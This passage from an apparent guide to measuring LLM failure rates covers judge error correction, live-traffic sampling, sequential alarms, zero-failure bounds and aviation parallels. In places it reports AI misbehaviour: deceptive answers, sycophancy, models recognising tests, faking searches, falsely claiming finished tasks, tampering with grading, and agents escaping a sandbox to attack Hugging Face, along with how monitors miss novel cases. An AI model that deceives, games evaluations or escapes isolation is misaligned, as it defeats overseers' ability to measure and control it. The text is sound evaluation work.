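In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3 than Qwen 2.5, mainly because they missed many of Gemma 3's wrong answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The raw verdicts also put Gemma 3 behind, but only by about 12 points, so the correction made the error worse. Using separate error rates for each model eliminated the statistically significant wrong result but left intervals more than 98 points wide. PPI++ with separate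 labels correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, along with the difference between them and its confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, using shared error rates is indefensible, but they can still mislead when it includes zero. In mathematics, both intervals included zero and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 9 points with one judge and 6 with the other, and the intervals for those gaps again excluded zero. This shows that the problem can occur even when the judge and subject stay the same, though two subjects and two small models are too few to show how often. The difference in $J$ can also miss a harmful change, because TPR and FPR can rise together and leave $J$ unchanged, so the shop should also compare the two rates separately.

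Checking whether old error rates still hold takes much of the labour that reusing them was meant to save. If the shop labels 335 answers from a new version and compares their false-alarm rate with the old one, the comparison has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. A smaller change can reverse the verdict. With 6.6% of answers flagged, a fall in the false-alarm rate from 4% to 2% raises the corrected failure rate from 3.0% to 5.2%. After a substantial change to the assistant, the shop should therefore label a new random sample and apply PPI++ to it. A new judge requires much less work, because the staff's existing labels remain valid and the shop only has to run the new judge on the labelled answers and the large sample.

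## Observation of deployed systems: evaluating a sample of live traffic

After the refund assistant passes its test, the shop puts it on the website. The 3% failure rate applies to the version the shop tested and the questions customers were asking at the time, and both can change after release. The shop therefore keeps grading a sample of the assistant's real answers, a practice called production sampling, and compares their failure rate with the 5% tolerance every month.

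### Why a pass before release goes out of date

Many tests use prompts chosen for their difficulty. These prompts show how a system handles hard cases, but give little idea of its failure rate in ordinary use. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared failure rates on difficult prompts and in real traffic for the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed answer to 21% of the difficult prompts in the harassment category. In real traffic, the rate was 63 per 100,000 answers, more than 300 times lower.

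Results on the difficult prompts were also bad at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall in real use. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate for a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the difficult prompts predicted the right direction in only seven. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, disallowed answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 in real use.

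Models can often recognise a test, too. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts came from a test or from real use. It classified about 99% or more of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real ones. This is a good reason to check whether a model behaves differently when tested, though it doesn't prove that it does.

After release, the system can change without the shop's knowledge. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes an incident in March 2023, when developers noticed that GPT-4 was following instructions differently although nobody had announced an update. Posts on a developer forum revealed the change about 168 hours after it began. No monitoring alert had fired, because every request still returned an answer without a software error.

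The shop can also cause the problem itself. Suppose it shortens the refund period for sale goods to 14 days but forgets to update the policy text that the assistant receives. The assistant's answers will be the same as last month's, and some of them will now be wrong.

### From live traffic to a failure rate

Production sampling takes six steps:

1. Choose which answers to grade, and record how.
2. Remove personal data such as names, addresses and order numbers.
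3. Have the judge grade the answers, with the policy and order data that applied at the time.
4. Send some of the answers to people, including some that the judge passed.
5. Estimate the failure rate, with a confidence bound.
6. Raise an alarm if the evidence shows that the rate is above the tolerance.

Removing personal data can damage the evidence. If the software blanks out every date, nobody can check a refund deadline. The shop could instead shift all the dates in a conversation by the same random number of days, which hides the real dates but keeps the 30-day gap. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, describes tests in which GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that its removal of personal data caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other.

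Privacy rules and technical limits also restrict which conversations a company can sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. Their rates describe the traffic they included and could be wrong for the traffic they left out. If the refund shop couldn't process photographs, its sample would omit every customer who sent a picture of a damaged parcel.

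### Random, stratified and trigger-based samples

In a simple random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in the traffic. But the sample will contain few answers to uncommon questions. If 1% of the shop's questions are about gifts, about ten of 1,000 sampled answers will be about gifts.

A stratified sample divides the traffic into groups and draws a chosen number from each. The shop could review 200 answers about gifts and 800 others. Suppose it finds 20 failures among the gift answers (10%) and 24 among the others (3%). Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives

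$$0.01\times 10\% + 0.99\times 3\% \approx 3.1\%$$

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that evaluates a sample of live traffic every week. People grade about 300 of the short texts that explain recommendations to users. The sample includes texts that the LLM judge approved, approved after revision, or rejected, with extra weight on new catalogue items, where the team expects the judge to go wrong first.

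A trigger-based sample contains answers selected because of an event, such as a complaint, a thumbs-down or a request for a human. The shop should read these answers because they are an easy way to find faults, but it can't estimate a failure rate from them, even if it has thousands. OpenAI tests its models on conversations that users flagged for factual errors, and warns in the GPT-5.5 card that these are not representative of traffic.

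The shop can't work out its failure rate from complaints alone, because the number of complaints also depends on how often a wrong answer leads to one. If $N$ is the number of answers, $p$ the failure rate and $c$ the chance that a wrong answer leads to a complaint, the shop should expect $Npc$ complaints. Sixty complaints in a month of 100,000 answers could mean a failure rate of 3% if one wrong answer in 50 leads to a complaint, or 0.6% if one in ten does.

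Customer complaints are also an unreliable guide to errors. A customer who is wrongly told that she has 60 days to claim a refund complains only when the shop refuses it weeks later, while a customer who is correctly told that his 30 days are over may complain at once.

### The two-group review

The judge's verdicts are a good way to stratify a sample. Suppose the judge grades all of the month's 100,000 answers and flags 6.6% of them. Staff then review 200 randomly chosen flagged answers and 200 randomly chosen unflagged ones, without knowing which group each answer came from.

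| Group | Share of traffic | Answers reviewed | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6.6% | 200 | 82 |
| Unflagged | 93.4% | 200 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is

$$0.066\times\frac{82}{200} + 0.934\times\frac{0}{200} \approx 2.7\%$$

All of this 2.7% comes from failures that the judge flagged. The staff found no failures among the unflagged answers, but they checked only 200 of 93,400. With no failures in 200, the exact 95% upper bound on that group's failure rate is about 1.5%. Unflagged answers make up 93.4% of traffic, so missed failures could add up to about $0.934\times 1.5\% \approx 1.4$ percentage points to the overall rate.

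A bound for the whole month must also allow for chance in the flagged group. Splitting the 5% error between the groups gives 97.5% bounds of about 3.2 points for flagged failures and 1.7 points for unflagged ones. These add up to 4.9%, so the assistant is narrowly within its tolerance.

The true rate is probably above 2.7%. In the earlier validation set, 3 of the 939 answers that the judge passed were failures. If that share still holds, a review of 200 unflagged answers has a 53% chance of finding no failures, and the true rate is about 3.0%. One failure among the 200 would have added 0.47 points to the estimate, 14 times as much as one more failure among the flagged answers. The shop should therefore have a second person check any failure in the unflagged group before accepting it. It should also spend extra reviewing time on that group, since finding no failures in 600 unflagged answers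 would reduce the 1.4 points to less than half a point.

Teams that review only flagged outputs can miss unfamiliar kinds of problems. OpenAI, for example, uses a monitor to rate misbehaviour by its internal coding agents from 0 to 4, and people mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4. To test the monitor on unfamiliar misbehaviour, the company removed the descriptions of known kinds from the monitor's instructions, one at a time. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at 3, so most would not have reached a reviewer. OpenAI is building further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

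### Alarms that allow for constant checking

Daily checks on a live system raise false alarms for the same reason that a bad assistant eventually passes if it is tested repeatedly. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in 30 days is about 79%. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect for the common practice of retesting the gap between judge and human verdicts every time a new result arrives. This practice raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed.

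The paper recommends "anytime-valid" methods, which stay reliable however often someone looks. One way to build such an alarm is to adapt the running score from Wald's sequential test so that it starts at 1 and bets against the assistant. If the shop bets that the failure rate has risen from 5% to 8%, the score after $t$ human-labelled answers is

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(\frac{0.08}{0.05}\right)^{x_i}\left(\frac{0.92}{0.95}\right)^{1-x_i}$$

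where $x_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable answer. Each failure multiplies the score by 1.6, and each acceptable answer lowers it by about 3%. If the true rate is 5% or less, the score doesn't grow on average. A theorem by Jean Ville from 1939 then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The shop can check daily and raise an alarm at 20.

If the true failure rate is 10%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 165 labelled answers, and if it is 8%, after about 370. A rise to 6% will usually cause no alarm, because the bet was on 8%. Good results also delay later alarms. After 1,000 answers at a 3% failure rate, the score will typically have fallen below a ten-millionth, and a jump to 10% would then take about 1,100 more answers to trigger an alarm. The shop can restart the score every month, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

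Human labels are slow to collect, so researchers have tried to speed up alarms with a judge. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with the verdicts of a monitoring LLM, much as PPI does. In one experiment, the researchers gave a small question-answering model increasingly hard prompts from step 200, and its true failure rate passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500 and the comparison method at about step 530, so the judge cut the delay from about 250 steps to about 220. False alarms stayed below the 15% the researchers had allowed.

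Many monitoring systems track measures that are easier to observe than failures, such as response times or changes in what users ask. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practice, these substitutes are better at detecting a change than at showing whether it does harm. A rush of gift questions before Christmas would set off an alarm for changed inputs even if the assistant answered them all correctly. The same alarm would miss the 14-day rule for sale goods, because the rule changes the correct answers but not the questions customers ask. Only two of the reviewed sources monitored for changes in the correct answers.

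### Has the assistant changed, or the judge?

Suppose the judge flagged 6.6% of answers in May and flags 9.2% in June. The assistant may have become worse, or the provider may have updated the judge's model. *Who Drifted* distinguishes these causes with an anchor set, a collection of human-labeled outputs that the current judge regrades at regular intervals. The outputs stay the same, so any change in their verdicts must come from the judge.

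The shop already has such a set in its 1,005 validation answers, of which the judge originally flagged 66. If the judge still flags about 66 of them in June, the extra flags come from the assistant's new answers. If it flags 92, the judge has become stricter. The shop should allow for a few verdicts that flip by chance. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends repeating this kind of check whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and also on a schedule, because users of a commercial model can't see every change.

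An anchor set can't show that an unchanged judge has become less accurate on new kinds of answer, such as those produced after the engineers gave the assistant a neater layout. Only new human labels can show this. The team that grades 300 recommendation texts a week collects such labels, and its judge stayed within the range of human disagreement on every measure during a large live trial. That range widens when people disagree more, which makes the test fairer on hard cases but also allows the judge to make more mistakes and still pass.

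Teams sometimes change the judge on purpose, for instance by rewriting the rubric. The new rate cannot be compared with the old one until the new judge regrades the old outputs.

### OpenAI's measurements of deception and distress

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported how often two reasoning models gave deceptive answers, meaning answers that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. An automated monitor checked the models' written reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model, o3, and about 2.1% from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking.

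OpenAI also published the monitor's precision (81%) and detection rate (84%) on an internal dataset, which few developers do. These figures aren't enough to calculate the true rates of deception, because precision depends on how many deceptive conversations the dataset contained. If half were deceptive, the false-alarm rate would be about 20%, and the monitor would flag about a fifth of all traffic or more. It flagged only 2.1% of the newer model's traffic, so its false-alarm rate there can't be higher than that. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, correcting for both false alarms and missed cases gives true rates of about 4.6% for the older model and 1.3% for the newer one. With no false alarms, the rates would be 5.7% and 2.5%. The newer model has the lower rate in both cases, assuming the monitor is equally accurate on both models.

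The same card covers factual errors, using a judge that could search the web. OpenAI reports at least one major false claim in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's. People who checked individual claims agreed with the judge on only 75% of them. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge was usually more accurate. That may be true, but they don't report rechecking the claims on which the people and the judge agreed. The difference between the two models is large enough to be believable, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

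OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) deals with much rarer events. It estimates how many users show possible signs of a mental health crisis or emotional dependence on the chatbot, and how much an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that broke the company's guidelines.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
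| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in bad responses, live traffic | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in bad responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable responses in automated tests, before and after | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

The first column's live and test results cover mental health conversations more broadly. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other results compare it with an earlier GPT-5, so the rows can't be checked against each other directly. All the rows indicate an improvement. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of responses, so a single clinician's labels would be an unreliable standard for any LLM judge here.

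The estimates in the first two rows are easily distorted because the events they measure are rare. Even a judge that wrongly flags 1 message in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms for every message with real signs of psychosis. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly alter the estimates.

The page says that bad responses in live traffic fell by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so readers can't tell whether it is within a given tolerance.

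### Faults that passed the tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the usual test sets had given good results and that the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

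User feedback was part of the cause. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and people sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. A trial that measures approval will not detect a fault that users like. Evaluating a random sample of live traffic would also have missed the flattery if the judge's rubric had no criterion for it, so somebody should regularly read a few real conversations without a rubric.

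OpenAI later added that criterion. In early live trials of gpt-5-main, the company graded a random sample of responses and found 69% less sycophancy than in GPT-4o for free users and 75% less for paying users. The sycophancy score on a fixed test set had fallen by 64%, so the two measurements roughly agreed.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. From 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. Later that month, one faulty change inserted stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and another exposed a bug that could drop the most likely next token. Users complained from early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation until late in the month. Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay in finding the faults. Its tests were noisy and missed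 them, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

A team can easily miss such a fault if its sample is small. The misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all of those answers had failed, a 3% failure rate would have risen only to about 3.8%. In a random sample of 400 answers, the standard error is 0.85 percentage points, so the team could not distinguish the rise from sampling error. With 10,000 answers, the standard error is 0.17 points, and the rise would be clear. Recording which server produced each answer would help more, because the team could then see that the failures were concentrated in one group.

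An average over requests also doesn't show how harm is distributed across users. In the worst hour, on 31 August, misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic has said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

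Anthropic had similar trouble in the spring of 2026, this time with changes to the product around the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three of them. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected a different share of the traffic at a different time. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. When engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests, one showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

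### Forecasting the live rate from old conversations

A team can use live traffic before a release as well as after it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut real conversations off after a user's message, replaced the old model's reply with one from the new model, and graded the new reply. After the release, they applied the same graders to real traffic and compared the rates from before and after. The refund shop could do this with last month's questions whenever it changes the assistant's prompt.

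OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the live results, although they had revised the method after the model's release. They report a median error across releases of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a forecast of 3% for the shop would mean a real rate between 2% and 4.5%, which is within the tolerance, but a forecast of 4% could mean a real rate of 6%.

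Some errors were far larger. The forecast rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where accuracy mattered more.

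The researchers traced the largest errors mainly to differences that engineers can reduce between the simulated and live settings. They also found that rates often varied more while a single model was deployed than between models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. Continued measurement after release is therefore necessary even when the forecast is good.

### What outsiders cannot check

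All of these measurements come from the companies that built the systems. The accounts of the sycophantic update and the Claude faults are more credible than most because they embarrass their publishers, but readers still see only what the companies chose to publish. An outsider can't draw a new sample of ChatGPT conversations, regrade the old one or find out whether the excluded traffic was worse. Others could assess a failure rate only if the developer published it along with at least the sample size, the rules for including conversations and the results of a human review of both flagged and unflagged outputs.

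Outsiders can use public data to estimate roughly how often failures occur in private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. They had recent OpenAI models write new final replies, graded these and compared the failure rates with those in private traffic. The estimates were typically within a factor of about three of the private rates, but the range that covered 95% of them extended to a factor of about 11. They showed roughly which failures are common and which are rare, but were too imprecise to test a tolerance.

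OpenAI also lets its own graders read a model's full reasoning, which outside researchers generally can't see. Hiding this reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for answers that conceal uncertainty. The largest errors were in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as false claims to have finished a task, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. Sheahan and Carroll could measure these errors only because they had OpenAI's private rates for comparison. An outsider who applies the method to another company's model can't tell how far off the estimate is.

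## What test results can and cannot support in a safety claim

Outsiders can't draw their own sample of the refund assistant's conversations, so they depend on how the shop words its results. The marketing department might like to write "Our assistant is safe." The strongest statement the evidence supports is longer:

> In May, the version then in use misstated the refund terms, by our rubric's definition, in fewer than 5% of its answers to website customers (95% confidence).

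Staff and judge together had put the upper bound for that month at 4.9%. In general, let $V$ be the version, $D$ the source of the inputs, $R$ the rubric for one kind of failure and $\alpha$ the tolerance. The claim is

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\bigl(V(x)\ \text{breaks}\ R\bigr) < \alpha \quad \text{at a stated confidence}$$

### What each part of the claim is for

If the shop doesn't say which version of the assistant it tested, readers will apply the figure to later versions too. The version includes the prompt, policy text, tools and settings, because changing any of them can change the answers.

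A 5% failure rate seems to apply to any question in any wording if it is reported without the source of the test inputs. Levy and Perl cite a finding that leading LLMs switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time after minor changes to the prompt's form. A failure rate measured with one wording may therefore be wrong for another.

The claim "The assistant fails on fewer than 5% of answers" would be too broad, because it would include leaks and insults that the graders weren't looking for. This vagueness is common. Quinn's *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks* describes a review of more than 440 benchmarks, about half of which tried to measure abstract ideas such as "harmlessness" without clearly defining them. If harmlessness is undefined, a reader can't tell from a 99% score which harms are rare.

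The failure rate depends on the rubric, even when everyone agrees on the topic. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner expects it to stay out of conversations about self-harm. A general safety classifier may pass a kind and sensible answer that the owner's rubric would fail, so the same answers can have two failure rates.

If a safety claim omits the tolerance, readers learn only that the assistant passed. They also need the confidence level, because without it they can't tell how small the sample may have been. A 3% failure rate in 200 answers wasn't enough to show that the assistant met its 5% tolerance.

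Even the full claim covers only wrong answers, not the harm they cause. To estimate harm, the shop assumes that a wrong answer costs $20 on average, and grading more answers doesn't test that assumption. Goh and colleagues add that safety scores don't measure usefulness. An assistant that refused every question would never misstate a deadline, but it wouldn't help anyone either.

### What a test with no failures shows

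The shop's tolerance for leaks of customer data is 1 in 100,000. A test of an assistant that meets it will often contain no leaks at all. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent outputs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

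After 400 outputs without a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as 0.75%. To lower that bound to 1 in 100,000, the shop needs about 300,000 outputs without a leak, which is three months of traffic. If one output leaks, the shop needs about 474,000 in total, and it should plan for that possibility beforehand. An assistant that leaks once in 200,000 outputs has half the allowed leak rate, but only a 22% chance of producing 300,000 outputs without a leak.

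These numbers assume that the grader notices every leak. With a judge that detects only a share TPR of them, the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\cdot\text{TPR}}$$

A judge that detects half the leaks therefore doubles the requirement to 600,000 outputs. That is still too few if the shop has only estimated the detection rate. Suppose it tried the judge on 20 known leaks and the judge caught 10. The 97.5% lower confidence bound on the detection rate is about 27%. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error each for the detection rate and the leak count, the shop needs about 1.36 million outputs.

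At a false-alarm rate of 4%, the judge flags about 12,000 of 300,000 acceptable outputs. People have to check them all, which takes about 400 hours at two minutes each. For an assistant exactly at the tolerance, the flagged outputs would also include about three real leaks. If reviewers miss one real leak in five, the detection rate of the whole process falls by a fifth.

The shop can't avoid this work by subtracting the expected false alarms, as it did for wrong deadlines. To estimate a 4% false-alarm rate with a standard error of 1 in 100,000, people would have to label about 384 million acceptable answers. At such low tolerances, a judge can only select outputs for people to check.

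### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers encountered this limit long before LLMs. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't establish failure rates as low as those required of flight control. Under the zero-failure bound, showing that a system meets aviation's maximum of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour takes about 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or some 340 years on a thousand computers running in parallel.

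Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written programs and letting them vote. The calculated failure rate is tiny only if the programs fail independently, and testing can't establish independence at such low rates either.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a failure-free record should lead someone to expect. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, the chance of getting through a further period $s$ after a period $t$ without failure is

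$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After 300,000 answers without a leak, the chance that the next 300,000 will also have none is only about one half. Someone with good reasons to expect a low leak rate could be more confident, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons, not from the test. Littlewood and Strigini found that such reasons, including good development methods and experience with similar products, were too weak to support a figure like $10^{-9}$.

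Aviation deals with this by controlling how developers write software. Levy and Perl describe DO-178, a standard that requires a traceable record of the development process, and report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under it. That claim depends on defining failure as a departure from the specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its specification required, but the specification was dangerous. An LLM's developers can't even trace each behaviour back to a written requirement, so aviation's safety record gives the shop little confidence in its LLM.

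### Gaps that a larger sample may leave open

A failure type that occurs once in 2,000 answers has about a 60% chance of being absent from the shop's 1,005 human-labelled answers. It would still affect 50 answers a month. The judge's 90% detection rate is an average over the 30 failures that staff happened to find, so it doesn't show whether the judge would detect this type. Staff can write examples of failures they are worried about and test the judge on them, but this doesn't help with failures that nobody has thought of.

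The judge may also make the same mistake as the assistant. Suppose an order arrives in two parcels and both models count the 30 days from the second, although under the policy they run from the first. The judge will pass all of these wrong answers, however many it grades. Staff who label a random sample will find the error if two-parcel orders are common, but they may miss it if such orders are rare, because the sample may not contain any. A judge from another company may pass these answers too, because judges share many errors.

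Customers who look for failures break the assumption that inputs arrive at random. If one in 1,000 attempts to get a false promise of a refund succeeds, a script that makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The customer can then post the successful wording online, and the failure rate may be close to 100% for everyone who copies it. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their proposed certificate because their method treats failures as natural, random events.

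Adversarial testing, in which people or AI agents hunt for failures, covers part of this gap. Like other tests with difficult prompts, it can't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on OpenAI's methods, notes that the results also depend on the auditors' techniques, access and resources. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines adversarial audits with fixed tests and monitoring.

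A change in how people use the system can mean that an accurate failure rate no longer supports the safety claim. Suppose the shop later lets the assistant pay refunds itself. The share of wrong answers may stay at 3%, but a wrong answer can now move money before anyone has checked it. Each failure can do more harm, so the old tolerance no longer applies.

Averages can also hide the worst cases. The judge caught 27 of the 30 failures in the validation set. If those 27 would have cost customers $5 each and the three it missed would have cost $500 each, the judge detected 90% of the failures but only about 8% of the harm. Goh and colleagues divide some risks by severity, for example by separating discriminatory language from hate speech. The shop could similarly report a detection rate for each level of loss, but it would need many more examples of expensive failures.

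### When a system can recognise a test

All the bounds assume that the assistant treats a test question as it would treat the same question from a customer. Let $p_{\text{test}}$ be the failure rate in tests and $p_{\text{use}}$ the rate in use on the same kind of questions. Then

$$p_{\text{use}} = p_{\text{test}} + \Delta$$

A larger test reduces the uncertainty about $p_{\text{test}}$ but gives no information about $\Delta$. If the system can't tell testing from use, $\Delta$ is zero. If it recognises a test and behaves differently, 300,000 test outputs without a failure don't put an upper bound on its failure rate in use.

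The difference between tests and real use can go in either direction. RBC-Ukraine reports an OpenAI finding that models with higher scores for "metagaming", or adjusting to a suspected evaluation, heeded warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. A tester who relied on the tests alone would have underestimated how often these models heed warnings.

Test results can also be wrong because the tested system interfered with scoring. If the system can alter the records, reach the grading software or produce text that sways the judge, an output that breaks the rubric may still pass. The shop measured its judge's detection rate on ordinary failures, so that rate doesn't apply when the system interferes. Testers have to keep the records and the grading outside the tested system's control. The refund assistant has no access to either, and the shop can grade ordinary customer conversations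 after release, so $\Delta$ is a minor worry for this product. It is a much larger worry for agents that can run code and work for hours.

### Barriers that reduce what a test must show

The shop doesn't have to establish a leak rate of 1 in 100,000 from the assistant's outputs alone, because its server blocks requests for other customers' files. A leak then requires the assistant to attempt one and the barrier to let it through. If $a$ is the rate of attempts and $b$ the share that get through, the leak rate is

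$$p = a\cdot b$$

The shop meets the tolerance if the attempt rate is below 1 in 1,000 and the barrier fails on fewer than 1% of attempts. If the 5% error is split equally between these two claims, the shop can show the first with about 3,700 outputs that contain no attempt, and the second with about 370 attempts, all of them blocked. The total is roughly 4,100 tests instead of 300,000.

This works only if the 370 attempts resemble those the assistant would make. The shop has to test separately for leaks that bypass the server rule, such as a neighbour's name in a delivery note. A barrier also needs a rule that code can apply, and no such rule can stop every misleading sentence about the policy.

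More capable systems may get around a barrier in ways its designers missed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that the company shouldn't rely on isolation alone. OpenAI now combines isolation with monitoring and other protections, and has its strongest models try to break out.

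Several layers are better than one, but multiplying their failure rates overstates the benefit if the same incidents get past more than one layer. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to programs that vote on an output, and it applies equally to an LLM judge that monitors a similar LLM.

### Human review of uncertain verdicts

A team can also send the cases on which its automatic graders disagree to people for review. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) examine this idea in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, using an experimental system for assessing surgical risks. The researchers, from the University of York and a hospital in Bradford, built the system to find out what evidence a safety argument would need, and nobody used it on patients.

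One LLM agent plays an anaesthetist and writes a summary of the patient's risks. Other agents play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own. An LLM judge compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's and gives a score from 0 to 100, made up of five weighted parts:

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist also lists | 30% |
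| Critical items, defined by fixed rules | 30% |
| Correct and specific statements | 20% |
| Same order of priority | 10% |
| Same practical steps | 10% |

If the anaesthetist misses one major critical item, the judge can give at most 0.4 out of 1 for the second part. Suppose the summary also contains nine of the specialist's ten risks and is otherwise perfect. The weighted total is $0.27 + 0.12 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.79$, or 79 out of 100, which the system grades as "medium" agreement. On its own, this average would hide a dangerous omission behind good marks for wording and priorities. The researchers therefore added a separate rule that limits the total to 69 after any major miss and sends the case to a person. Other teams that average several criteria should have a similar rule.

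The rule fails if both agents miss the same item. The paper's example is bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to oxygen for life. The high oxygen levels routine under anaesthesia can then cause severe and sometimes fatal lung damage. If neither agent finds the drug in an old record, their summaries agree and the judge can give a high score, so the case doesn't look uncertain and no person reviews it.

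Omissions are harder for an LLM judge to detect than wrong statements. Clegg and colleagues observe that most reports of adequate LLM judges in safety-critical work concern classification, where omission isn't a risk. To find what a summary leaves out, someone has to check the source. An exact search of the patient's record for "bleomycin" would help, but it would miss the drug in a record that lists only "ABVD", a drug combination that includes it.

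The researchers also found that the judge's explanation of its score wasn't reliable evidence of how it had reached that score. When asked, the judge gave a clear formula for the share of matching risks, but its prompt contained no such formula. The prompt also told the judge to "penalise" inaccuracies without specifying by how much. Clegg and colleagues conclude that a safety argument needs explicitly defined measures, traceable evidence and calculations done by ordinary code.

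Doing the arithmetic in code takes little effort and removes one source of error. But the code will add up the wrong numbers if the LLM doesn't recognise that "SpO₂" and "arterial oxygen saturation" are the same measurement. A safety claim also doesn't strictly require a repeatable calculation, because a judge whose verdicts vary can support that claim if the judge's detection rate is known.

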